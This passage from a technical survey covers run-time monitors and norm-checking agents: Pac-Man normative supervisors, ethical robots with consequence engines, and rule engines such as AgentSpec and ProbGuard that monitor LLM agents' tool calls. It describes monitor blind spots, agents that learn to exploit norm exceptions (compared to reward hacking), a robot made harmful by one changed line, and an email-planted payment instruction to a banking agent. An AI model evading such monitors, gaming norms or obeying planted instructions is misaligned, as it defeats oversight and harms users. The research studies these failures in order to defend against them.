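A monitor can also catch failures whose cause nobody foresaw, as long as the effects contradict something in the specification. The Curiosity constraint is about whether the mast opens, so it would cover dust in the hinge, a dead motor or a lost message. Similarly, the "out of model" verdict covers any reading that the model rules out, whatever the cause. The more precisely engineers describe normal behaviour, the more failures with unforeseen causes a monitor can detect, but it also raises more false alarms because more harmless behaviour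 violates the description.

A run-time monitor cannot catch errors caused by false beliefs it shares with the agent. In the cruise-control study, the agent and the monitor use the same software to determine whether it is safe to accelerate. If that software cannot recognise ice, the car can accelerate on an icy road without the monitor detecting a problem.

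## Simulation experiments with agents that check norms

The cruise-control monitor checked a simple condition, that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. Real traffic law is more complicated. Some clauses permit what others forbid, some conflict, many depend on vague words such as "suitable", and others apply only after somebody has broken a rule. Researchers have built agents that check norms of this kind as they act. Most of the quantitative results come from Pac-Man, an arcade game in which a program can record every violation.

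### Exceptions, conflicts and broken duties

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of two driving rules, that drivers may not proceed at a red light and that they may turn right at one if it is safe. A person understands that the permission is an exception to the ban. For a machine, engineers must also state that turning right counts as proceeding, because otherwise the ban would not cover right turns.

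Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Defeasible logic lets a program withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. Defeasible deontic logic combines the two, and in a simplified notation the traffic rules look like this:

- *turning right counts as proceeding*
- *red light ⇒ forbidden(proceeding)*
- *red light and safe ⇝ permitted(turning right)*

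The double arrow marks a defeasible rule, which holds unless something defeats it. The wavy arrow marks a defeater, which can block another rule's conclusion but cannot establish an obligation. To derive a prohibition, a theorem prover must find a supporting rule whose conditions hold, then show that every opposing rule either doesn't apply or loses to a stronger rule. If the road is clear, the defeater applies and no stronger rule overrides it, so the prover can't conclude that turning right is forbidden. If a pedestrian is crossing, the defeater doesn't apply, so the prover can derive the prohibition.

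Vague terms need "counts as" rules too. Neufeld suggests "moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe" as one of possibly many conditions for safety. The prover can apply this rule exactly, but someone has to choose the 1 m threshold.

When norms conflict, the prover needs a ranking of them. For example, a hospital robot might have to keep to the left of the corridor and also clear the way for stretchers. If a stretcher comes up on the left and engineers have ranked the stretcher rule higher, the prover derives only the duty to move over.

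The hardest case is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises when someone breaks another duty. In Forrester's paradox, the standard example, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Smith murders Jones, so he must do it gently. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from an obligatory act is also obligatory. Murdering gently involves murdering, so Smith would be obliged to murder Jones. According to *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), linear temporal logic can't properly express a duty that depends on a violation either, but defeasible deontic logic can.

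### Self-checks, supervisors and shields

In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, Stefania Costantini (2012) puts the check inside the agent. She adds temporal constraints to the agent's program, and the agent tests them at a frequency the designer chooses. Her logic, A-ILTL, attaches times to the usual operators. It can require that something happen between two given moments or recur at a fixed interval, which would suit the drone's duty to report.

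Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, describes checks with up to four parts. For a delivery drone they might be:

1. *Past events that switch the check on.* The drone has accepted a delivery.
2. *The property to test.* The drone adopts a plan for the delivery within 20 steps.
3. *Future events to watch for.* If the customer cancels, the property no longer matters.
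4. *A repair.* If the drone has no plan after 20 steps, it drops the goal and notifies its operator.

A repair can also change the agent itself, for instance by replacing a software component. Checks interrupt the agent's other work, so Costantini's method monitors only what the designer considers relevant, not the agent's whole state. Because the repair follows the violation, the method suits stalled plans and neglected goals better than irreversible acts. Costantini has built a prototype in DALI, an agent language she helped develop, and the 2012 paper illustrates it with one small application. This example shows how the parts fit together but not how often a repair succeeds.

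Neufeld's group put the check outside the decision-maker. Their agents use reinforcement learning, which means that they learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy, a function that picks an action for each situation, and nobody can read norms off it. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore add a separate reasoner that examines the options before the policy chooses. In Pac-Man, where the group forbade the agent to eat ghosts, each move goes as follows:

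1. The agent sends the supervisor its position, the ghosts' positions and condition, and the moves available.
2. A translator turns this data into facts, and adds the "counts as" rules that apply at that moment. If a ghost that Pac-Man could eat is in or next to the cell to the north, for example, moving north counts as eating it.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which moves the norms forbid or require.
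4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the policy picks the one with the highest expected reward from the rest.
5. If no move is left, the supervisor looks for the least bad one.

Most of the computation for a shield happens before the agent starts. As Neufeld and colleagues describe it, Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) generate the shield automatically from a safety property in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. Usually, a program works backwards, first marking every state that violates the property. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. At run time, the shield allows only actions that can't lead to a marked state. If the agent starts in an unmarked state, such an action is always available.

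The backward calculation lets a shield rule out moves that lead to danger later, which the supervisor can't do. If Pac-Man enters a dead end and a ghost blocks the way out, the supervisor reacts only when every move is already bad. A shield whose model covered the ghosts' movements would have marked the dead end beforehand. But the shield's guarantee depends on how accurate the model is, and engineers have to recompute the shield when the rules change. The supervisor checks the norms again at every move, so operators can change a norm while the agent is running. It also needs no model to predict what will happen next.

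### A move when every option breaks a norm

In one position that Neufeld and colleagues logged, one edible ghost is directly east of Pac-Man and another is just around the corner to the northwest. Pac-Man can move east, move west or stop. Moving east takes it into a ghost's cell. If it moves west or stops, a ghost could step into its cell. The supervisor counts any action that could reasonably end in eating a ghost as a violation, so it rules out all three actions.

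It then scores them. For each move, it adds the assumption that the move is obligatory, runs the prover again and reads the prover's log. The score is the number of rules that applied minus the number that were defeated. The group also tried adding a contrary-to-duty norm, "if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still". Here is a simplified count that includes only the two norms and leaves out the rules linking moves to eating:

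| Move | "Eat no ghosts" | "If you eat one, stand still" | Score without the added norm | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | broken | obeyed | −1 | 0 |
| East | broken | broken | −1 | −2 |
| West | broken | broken | −1 | −2 |

Without the added norm, the three moves tie. The supervisor then returns all three and the policy chooses between them. A policy trained to score points may well go after the ghost. With the added norm, the supervisor recommends only "stop", as it did in the group's test. The group presents a single worked decision rather than a batch of games, so it gives no figure for how often the norm changes the agent's behaviour.

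The score counts rules without weighing them, so breaking a grave norm counts the same as breaking a trivial one, and a norm that engineers happen to write as two rules can count double. The emergency-landing agent that Dennis and colleagues verified has the opposite problem because it ranks duties too strictly.

### What obeying the norms cost

The main experiments used a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts that move at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points per pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point with every move. If it eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become edible for a while and are worth 200 points each. Neufeld and colleagues trained a policy on 250 games and then ran 1,000 games under each set of norms:

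| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts or power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, keep away from power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts removed about 98% of the violations and hardly affected how often Pac-Man won. The average score fell by 398 points, about 340 of which were for ghosts it no longer ate. Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, so its safe success rate, the share of games won without eating one, was at least 86%. An agent that Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) had trained not to eat ghosts ate three in 100 games, too few to say which method is better.

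The group found the causes of the remaining violations in the logs. They proved that under this norm Pac-Man lacks a permitted move only when it is between two ghosts or in a dead end with a ghost at the mouth. In preliminary games with the blue-ghost rule, they found that Pac-Man could also eat a ghost after choosing a move that broke no norm. This happens when Pac-Man and the blue ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment, because the ghost becomes edible in time for Pac-Man to eat it. They added a rule against entering such dangerous spots, and Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games. It also ate none in the later 1,000 games without the added rule, so the improvement may have come from luck or better training.

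The bottom two rows of the table show what can go wrong. In the last row, the norm puts some of the food out of reach, so a Pac-Man that complies can't win. In the row above, the norm forbids power pellets. Pac-Man doesn't need them to win, but the norm created four more places where a ghost can trap it. The norm also exposed a flaw in the design, which is that the policy doesn't take the filter into account. When the policy's top-ranked move leads through a power pellet, the supervisor removes that move, and the second choice may be to stop. The same thing happens on the next turn, so Pac-Man can stand there until a ghost eats it.

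The checks took little computing time. On an ordinary laptop, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds per decision on average with the ghost ban, and 97 at most. Scoring the moves when none was permitted took 46 milliseconds on average and 114 at most, in which time a car at 30 mph travels about a metre and a half. However, these theories rarely had more than 50 rules, and Pac-Man never has more than five moves to compare.

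### Agents that learn around a norm

An exception to a norm can give a learning agent an incentive to break the norm. Neufeld and colleagues tested a version in which Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, but once it has eaten one, it may eat any number more. It broke the ban 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. They suggest that the points it collected under the permission trained the policy to get into positions where a violation was unavoidable. The difference between 55 violations and the 43 ghosts eaten under the plain ban is small enough to be chance. The incentive still exists, because one violation makes up to three more ghosts available, worth 600 points. Neufeld and colleagues propose withholding the reward for anything the agent gains by breaking a norm.

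Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this behaviour norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to earn reward without doing what its designers intended. For example, a taxi that may speed only with an injured passenger on board could learn to look for injured passengers, bringing about the exception that cancels the norm. Alcaraz proposes a mitigation strategy and a design called π-NoCCHIO, in which advisers for different stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies and the agent learns from the outcome. Alcaraz tests the design in simulated taxi worlds.

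Building the norms into training would also address the problem of a policy that doesn't account for its filter. In Neufeld's 2022 study, the supervisor lets the agent act freely during training and uses the prover only to check whether the norms forbid the action the agent took. If they do, the agent is punished. The agent learns separate estimates of future score and future punishment, and combines them either in a weighted sum or by giving priority to avoiding punishment. In a simplified Pac-Man game, both methods led to the same policy, whatever the size of the punishment. An agent trained this way can plan a route around a forbidden cell, but a learned policy offers fewer guarantees than a filter and needs retraining whenever the norms change.

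*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) also trains agents with penalties for violations, and reports case studies with exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations. Penalties handle Forrester's paradox quite naturally, because a gentle murder incurs one penalty and a brutal one incurs two, so an agent that is going to murder anyway does better to be gentle. According to AIhub, engineers have to tune the penalties by trial and error, which gets unwieldy when norms conflict, and even the best policy may not be the one with the fewest violations. A successor, *ordered* normative restraining bolts, makes each norm a separate objective for the agent to learn.

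### Turning the Highway Code into assertions

Researchers made up the norms in Pac-Man and could word them as they liked. In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) started instead from the UK Highway Code, which was written for people. They turn its rules into assertions, which are conditions that can be tested at each time step using a database of vehicle positions and road lanes.

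Rule 163 says that a driver should "not get too close to the vehicle you intend to overtake". The translation has four steps:

1. Isolate one testable clause. A single rule may need five to ten assertions, and the Code has several hundred rules.
2. Rephrase it as a question for an outside observer. As the car begins to cross the centre line, is it too close to the vehicle in front?
3. Write the question as a logical condition. The rule doesn't define "too close", so the group chose the car's stopping distance, meaning the distance it covers while a driver reacts and then brakes.
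4. Have a person review the result, as there is no automatic way to confirm that it matches the rule.

The group fitted a formula to the Code's own table of stopping distances. With the speed *v* in miles per hour and the distance in metres, it is:

*stopping distance = 0.3v + (0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v²)*

The first term is the distance covered while reacting, and the bracket is the braking distance. At 25 mph the total is about 17 metres. The engineers' choice is defensible, but the law does not prescribe it. Harper and colleagues give this clause as a worked example and report no experiment with it.

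They did test a clause of Rule 162, under which a driver should make sure before overtaking that "the road is sufficiently clear ahead". How much road is sufficient depends on both cars' speeds and on how sharply the driver pulls out and cuts back in. The group calculated the distance needed for three driving styles. They then simulated a car passing a parked vehicle at 25 mph, always on the same path, while another car approached at 25 mph from one of three starting points. The assertion compared the distance between the moving cars at the start of the manoeuvre with the distance that each style requires:

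| Simulated run | Distance to oncoming car | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76 m | fail | pass | pass |
| Near miss | 58 m | fail | fail | pass |
| Head-on collision | 36 m | fail | fail | fail |

The simulated car's path was close to the nominal style, and by that standard the verdicts match what happened. But an outside monitor may not have information about which style the car is using. A monitor set to the relaxed style reports a violation in a run that ended safely, while one set to the aggressive style passes a run in which the cars came within a metre of each other. Someone still has to choose the setting that determines what "sufficiently" means. Three runs on one straight road are too few to show how often such an assertion would be right in traffic.

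An agent also needs to keep checking after a manoeuvre begins. The group analysed a video of a human driver who pulled out to overtake on a road that looked empty, then met a car that had been hidden by a dip and a slight bend. Three of their four distance checks failed about six seconds into the manoeuvre, as soon as the oncoming car became visible. The image was poor in light rain, and the verdict returned to "pass" for a few frames before settling on "fail". The video gave no speeds, so the group assumed that every vehicle was travelling at the speed limit. They had not yet turned all the measurements into working assertions.

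Some clauses can't be checked from outside the car. Under Rule 163, drivers should use their mirrors and glance into the blind spot before moving out, and should not assume that they can follow another overtaking vehicle. A car's position and speed don't show whether it followed either instruction. Harper and colleagues conclude that the car would have to report what it perceived and how it decided, and they know of no standard for such reports. A BDI agent could produce such a report from its stored beliefs, including the order in which it acquired them, but the monitor would have to rely on it to establish that the blind spot was clear.

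## Robots that simulate the consequences of their actions

A robot with a simulator can predict what would follow a move, which the supervisor in Pac-Man couldn't do. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and his colleagues built a robot that simulates each possible action before it moves. It scores the predicted results for itself and for anyone nearby, and uses the scores to choose an action. They call the part that does this a consequence engine.

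### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, give the example of a person walking towards a hole in the ground while a robot stands nearby. The robot has four possible actions. Danger scores run from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a low-speed collision scores 4:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls in |
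| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | robot collides with person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest danger score for the person, which in this case is the collision. A monitor that blocked all collisions would have prevented the robot from rescuing the person, because colliding was the only way to do so.

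The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can also work without it. In the experiments it went through this loop every half second:

1. A tracking system reports where the robot and the others are and which way they are heading.
2. The engine resets its simulator to the current situation and discards its earlier predictions.
3. It simulates the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 actions. Each action is a point on a grid for the robot to move to. The engine assumes that the others will keep going in a straight line at their current speed.
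4. It scores the actions. Getting nearer to the robot's goal raises the score, and ending up in the hole lowers it. If the simulation shows somebody else in danger, a stronger term favours moving towards them.
5. It passes the scores to the controller, which carries out the best action.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, or 30 actions of 10 seconds each. On the same computer, looking further ahead would leave the robot fewer actions to choose from.

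### Trials with one and two robots in danger

Winfield's group tested the consequence engine on e-pucks, which are small, simple mobile robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 cm square. Robot A had the engine, and robots H and H2 stood in for people. H and H2 couldn't detect the hole, but they turned away from obstacles, so A could save one by getting in its way.

When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, deflected H and then went on to its goal in every run. Winfield and colleagues don't give the number of runs for these two trials.

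In the third trial, H and H2 both headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in about 58% (19 runs) and both in 9% (3 runs). It saved neither in the other 14, because the engine did not favour either H or H2 and A tried to rescue both. In one such run, A had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds it was too late to save either.

Most of the rescues depended on noise. The robots never started from exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes predicted danger for one of them first. A then went to help that robot and occasionally had time to save the other as well. The 58% figure therefore reflects irregular starts more than A's abilities, and more precise equipment might have led to fewer rescues.

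The group decided not to add a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics rather than engineering. But part of the problem is an engineering one, familiar from Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic example. The engine starts afresh every half second and stores no intention. If A had picked either robot, even at random, and kept to its choice, it would probably have saved at least one far more often. However, starting afresh also corrects the errors that build up when H doesn't travel in a perfectly straight line.

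The laboratory made prediction unusually easy. Tracking cameras supplied the positions, the simulator ran on a separate laptop, and the engineers had programmed the arena into it beforehand, so A couldn't respond to a change in its surroundings. H also behaved much as A's model predicted, whereas a person might stop, speed up or step round the robot. The trials are good evidence that a real robot can run the whole loop fast enough to act on the results, and they exposed a design fault that might not have been obvious on paper. They don't show how often such a robot would save a person. Even if the trials were repeated under identical conditions, the chance of saving at least one H would be uncertain, because 33 runs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 73%.

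Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, writes that his group does not claim its robot is ethical in a formal sense that an ethicist might accept. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* quotes the view that such a robot can take account of one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions. This is a much weaker claim than saying it can choose the right action all things considered.

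### Checking the engine's choices

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the engine so that the model checker AJPF could examine it. They replaced the arena with a 25-square grid that had a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one step, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

The group used AJPF to prove that if the robot believes the first person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen into the hole. They then exported the model to the probabilistic model checker PRISM, where the first person never fell in but the second did with a probability of about 72%. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to the robot starting with a move to the far corner, which put the hole between it and the second person. The odds were very different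 from those in the laboratory, mainly because the grid was so crude, so although the calculation was exact, we can learn little from it about the e-pucks.

The group got a more useful result by checking the engine without modelling a particular world. They gave it four abstract actions. For each one, AJPF tried every combination of four bad outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. Each action had 16 possible combinations, so the four actions together had 65,536 possible sets of predictions. In every set, the engine selected an action predicted to put the person in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do the same. It selected an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every alternative was predicted to do the same or harm the person.

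The engine has limits that the proof doesn't address. It simulates one action at a time, so it can't detect that an action will lead to a position where every later choice is bad. It also always ranks people before robots, so it would let the robot be destroyed rather than move it slightly too close to someone.

### Asimov's laws as an ordering of harms

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the approach to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. They tested it with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the code of ethics. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless that conflicts with the first law, and protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two.

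Their robot combined its predictions into a single score for each action. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, found such scores hard for people to follow and hard to verify, so they programmed the choice as a BDI agent that compares possible tasks one law at a time. It uses three relations, where *x* and *y* are tasks:

- *x ≺hd y* means that *x* leaves the human farther from danger than *y* does.
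- *x ≺ro y* means that *x* brings the robot closer to its objective, such as a place the human has ordered it to go to.
- *x ≺rd y* means that *x* leaves the robot farther from danger.

The agent first compares tasks by the danger to the human. If they tie, it compares them by the robot's objective, and if they tie again, by the danger to the robot. Each comparison has a threshold beyond which tasks count as equal. In most of the experiments the danger threshold was 1.5 metres, so two tasks that both kept the human farther than that from danger tied on the first comparison. The thresholds stop small changes in sensor readings from altering the decision, but whoever sets the danger threshold also decides how much danger to the human overrides an order.

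The group turned the laws into three formulas. *B current(t₁)* means that the agent believes *t₁* is its current task, and *t₂* is the alternative.

1. *always ( B current(t₁) → not (t₂ ≺hd t₁) )*

   The robot never chooses a task if the alternative would leave the human safer.

2. *always ( (B current(t₁) and t₂ ≺ro t₁) → t₁ ≺hd t₂ )*

   If the alternative would carry out the order better, the robot's choice must leave the human safer.

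3. *always ( (B current(t₁) and t₂ ≺rd t₁) → (t₁ ≺ro t₂ or t₁ ≺hd t₂) )*

   If the alternative would be safer for the robot, its choice must carry out the order better or leave the human safer.

(These versions follow the group's explanations in words. The paper prints the first formula with the tasks reversed and the third with *≺hd* and *≺rd* swapped. These are presumably slips, since the first formula as printed would be false whenever the robot chose a task because it was safer for the human.)

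With two tasks to choose from, AJPF verified each formula in under a minute, exploring 1,192 states. With three tasks, the group abandoned the attempt after a week. The checker was trying every combination of comparison results, including impossible ones in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1. Such a cycle has no best task, so the agent chooses none. The three formulas allow this because they restrict only the tasks that the agent does choose. A fourth property, that the agent eventually chooses some task, failed.

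The group then excluded cycles, which cut the number of states to about 1.7 million. AJPF verified each of the three formulas in 64 to 76 hours, and the fourth property in about three days. In their supplementary material, Bremner and colleagues argue informally that real distances and times can't produce a cycle, assuming no two tasks have exactly the same distance or time. They suggest checking such assumptions with a run-time monitor, as in the cruise-control study.

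During verification, AJPF supplied the results of the comparisons and never ran the robot's simulator. The formulas therefore hold whether or not the simulator's predictions are correct. The simulator assumes that a person walks in a straight line to whichever object is closest to their direction of travel, and that they stop half a metre from the robot. If the robot wrongly predicts that someone will stop, it can let them walk into danger without violating any of the three formulas.

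The physical tests were five demonstrations in which one NAO robot played the human. Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each, which they describe as representative of several. In one demonstration, the "human" ordered the other robot to go to a dangerous object and then headed there too. The robot first intercepted the "human" and made it stop. It then obeyed the order and walked towards the dangerous object, as the laws require.

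The robot predicted walking times inaccurately, so in the early rescues it approached from the side instead of waiting on the human's path. It still intercepted the human because it revised its plan about once a second, and the human walked at only 2 cm per second and the robot at 4, which left plenty of time for corrections. In the last demonstration, the group added a rule that favoured reaching the interception point early when the human was still far from danger. The robot then met the human on the human's path, though much closer to the dangerous object.

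### Changing one line of the program

A robot that can predict how to help someone can also predict how to harm them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how little an engineer would have to change to make a helpful robot harmful. Their experiment imitated a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One NAO robot played the human and had to walk to one of two positions on the floor without knowing which was correct. A second NAO, the assistant, had this information. It could do nothing, walk to either position, or point to either one, and it assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed.

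The assistant predicted where both robots would end up after each action, and scored each robot's final position by its distance *d* in metres from the wrong answer:

*q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))*

The score is about 0.08 at the wrong position and more than 0.99 a metre away from it. One line of the program then determined which score the assistant tried to maximise:

| Version | Score to maximise | What the assistant did |
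|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the human's | pointed to the correct position if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | its own | went to the correct position itself, whatever the human chose |
| Aggressive | minus the human's | pointed to the wrong position if the human was heading for the correct one |

When the human was already heading for the wrong position, the aggressive assistant did nothing. The group ran each version three times with the human starting towards the correct position and three times towards the wrong one. These are too few runs to measure reliability, but one clear case is enough to show that such a small change can have this effect.

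The aggressive version is stronger evidence for the danger than the competitive version, because it exploits the assistant's prediction that the human will trust its advice. In the competitive version, any robot that had the correct answer could walk to it without a model of the human, so an ethical robot adds little to that risk.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shutting it down if the check failed. They thought this was unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation. Winfield later said it was "hardly surprising" that the change was easy, in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots*, he raised the possibility that engineers shouldn't build such robots, because somebody could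 hack them.

Formal verification offers a partial defence. An agent that reversed its preference about the human's safety would violate the first Asimov formula, so an inspector would find the change by running the model checker on the program installed in the robot. But the inspector would need access to that program, which a manufacturer who meant to sell aggressive robots would have no reason to grant unless the law required it.

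## Benchmark studies of rule checks on language-model agents

An inspector with access to a BDI agent's program can check how it ranks a person's safety against an order, but a language-model agent has no list of beliefs and goals that another program could look up. It computes each action from billions of numerical weights and the text it has received so far. It can write out reasons for an action, but those reasons may not match the process that produced the action. Ferrando also points out that a model's statement that someone approved an action isn't evidence that they did.

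A monitor can read the agent's tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a request to send money that names a payee and an amount. The agent affects the outside world mainly through these calls, so a monitor placed between the model and its tools can hold a call back while it checks a rule. It can also use earlier calls, their results and the user's messages. Engineers therefore have to write rules about requests and records. For example, they have to replace "never intend to pay a stranger" with something like "never release a payment to an account that is not on this list".

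### One payment through a rule engine

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing such rules and software that enforces them. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. This Bob is the user's son and often receives money, but the agent might one day confuse him with a colleague called Bob. A rule to guard against this has three working parts:

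*trigger: Transfer; check: not is_to_family_member; enforce: user_inspection*

The proposed transfer then goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes the transfer, and AgentSpec intercepts the call before it runs.
2. AgentSpec looks for rules that a transfer triggers, and finds this one.
3. It runs the check, a short function that somebody has written for this purpose. If the recipient is the son, the condition is false and the payment goes ahead.
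4. If the recipient is the colleague, AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm.
5. If the user agrees, the transfer runs. Otherwise AgentSpec cancels it.

A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action instead, or have a language model re-examine the situation. The check is only as reliable as the function that implements it. If that function compares first names instead of account numbers, it can allow a payment to a colleague who shares the intended recipient's first name.

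Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write and run code, on simulated household robots and on self-driving software. The rules prevented more than 90% of the unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in ten categories of household task, and every violation in the driving scenarios. Checking took milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they gave less complete protection. For household robots, about 96% of the actions the generated rules flagged were hazardous (precision), but the rules caught only 71% of hazardous actions (recall). In driving, the generated rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

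### Rules that depend on earlier events

Some harmful tool calls look exactly like harmless ones. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two recorded runs of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the payment goes to an account that also appears in the past transactions. In the other run, an attacker has planted a payment instruction in an email, and the money goes to an account that appears only in that email.

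A rule that reads only the final call can't separate these runs, because each call is an ordinary payment to an account number. The difference lies in what came before. In temporal logic, the rule for every payee *p* is:

*always ( transfer(p) → previously known_payee(p) )*

"Previously" means at some earlier point in the trace. Engineers could also write custom code that remembers past payees, and AgentSpec supports some rules about history. Kekatos and colleagues argue that a logical formula is easier to audit and reuse in another application than such code.

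### Predicting a violation from earlier runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of a violation in advance. It illustrates this with a household robot that must follow the rule "never leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on". The robot has not yet broken the rule when it leaves the kitchen with the stove on, but a monitor that waits for the eleventh minute can't prevent the violation.

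Engineers record many runs and reduce each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. ProbGuard then counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, a probability of about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard also adds a small constant to every possible transition, so that one missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero. At run time, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold.

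Suppose, with invented numbers, that an absent robot has a 0.3 probability of returning in any given minute, and that engineers set ProbGuard to intervene when the probability of staying safe falls below 0.6. After five minutes away, the robot has five minutes left to return. The probability of staying safe is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, so ProbGuard does nothing. After eight minutes, the probability is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, so ProbGuard intervenes with two minutes left. The calculation works only if the recorded state includes the time away, because the next step in a Markov chain depends only on the current state.

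In household tasks, ProbGuard cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% when it responded to warnings by prompting the agent again, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Halting the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was prompted again. In driving scenarios, warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds before at a stricter threshold. Typical warning times may be much shorter than these maximums.

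*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, repeats the household result but gives 80.4% as the monitored agent's completion rate. The figure is relative to the unmonitored agent's rate, so if the unmonitored agent finished half of its tasks, the monitored one finished about 40%.

To estimate probabilities, ProbGuard needs recordings of the same kind of agent doing the same kind of work. Those probabilities may not hold for a new model or for an agent that reacts unexpectedly to being prompted again.

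### Proving the policy in advance

According to Dantas and colleagues, Google's VeriGuard system generates a policy for the agent's behaviour, verifies the policy by proof before deployment, and then uses it as a monitor at run time. The proof does not cover the language model itself. It also requires engineers to fix a finite policy in advance, whereas the agent may make up a new plan at any moment.

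The four methods would treat a $100 payment to an unfamiliar Bob differently:

| Method | Response to the payment | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per-call rule (AgentSpec) | asks the user, because this Bob isn't family | the rule ignores how the agent came to propose the payment |
| Temporal monitor | raises an alarm, because the account is missing from earlier records | a first payment to an honest supplier also raises an alarm |
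| Prediction (ProbGuard) | intervenes if similar runs often ended badly | the recorded runs don't resemble this one |
| Proved policy (VeriGuard) | blocks the payment if the policy forbids it | the policy meets its formal contract, but the contract is wrong |

### Translating rules into logic

Somebody has to translate a rule from English into a formal language before any of these methods can use it, and language models could greatly reduce this work. Dantas and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL, a formal language for automated planners. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations meant the same as the original, compared with 34.2% for the best model trained specially for the task.

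A formula can be perfectly well formed and still say the wrong thing. Take the rule "get approval before sending a report". A model might translate it as:

*always ( report → eventually approval )*

Any LTL monitor will accept this formula, but an agent can satisfy it by sending the report first and getting approval a week later.

The Planetarium figures are weak evidence about safety rules because they describe planning tasks and GPT-4o dates from 2024. For translation into temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90% of formulas are well formed, but give no comparable figure for how many are correct. The AgentSpec rules that o1 wrote flagged 87% of risky code, perhaps because their fixed form leaves few choices to get wrong.

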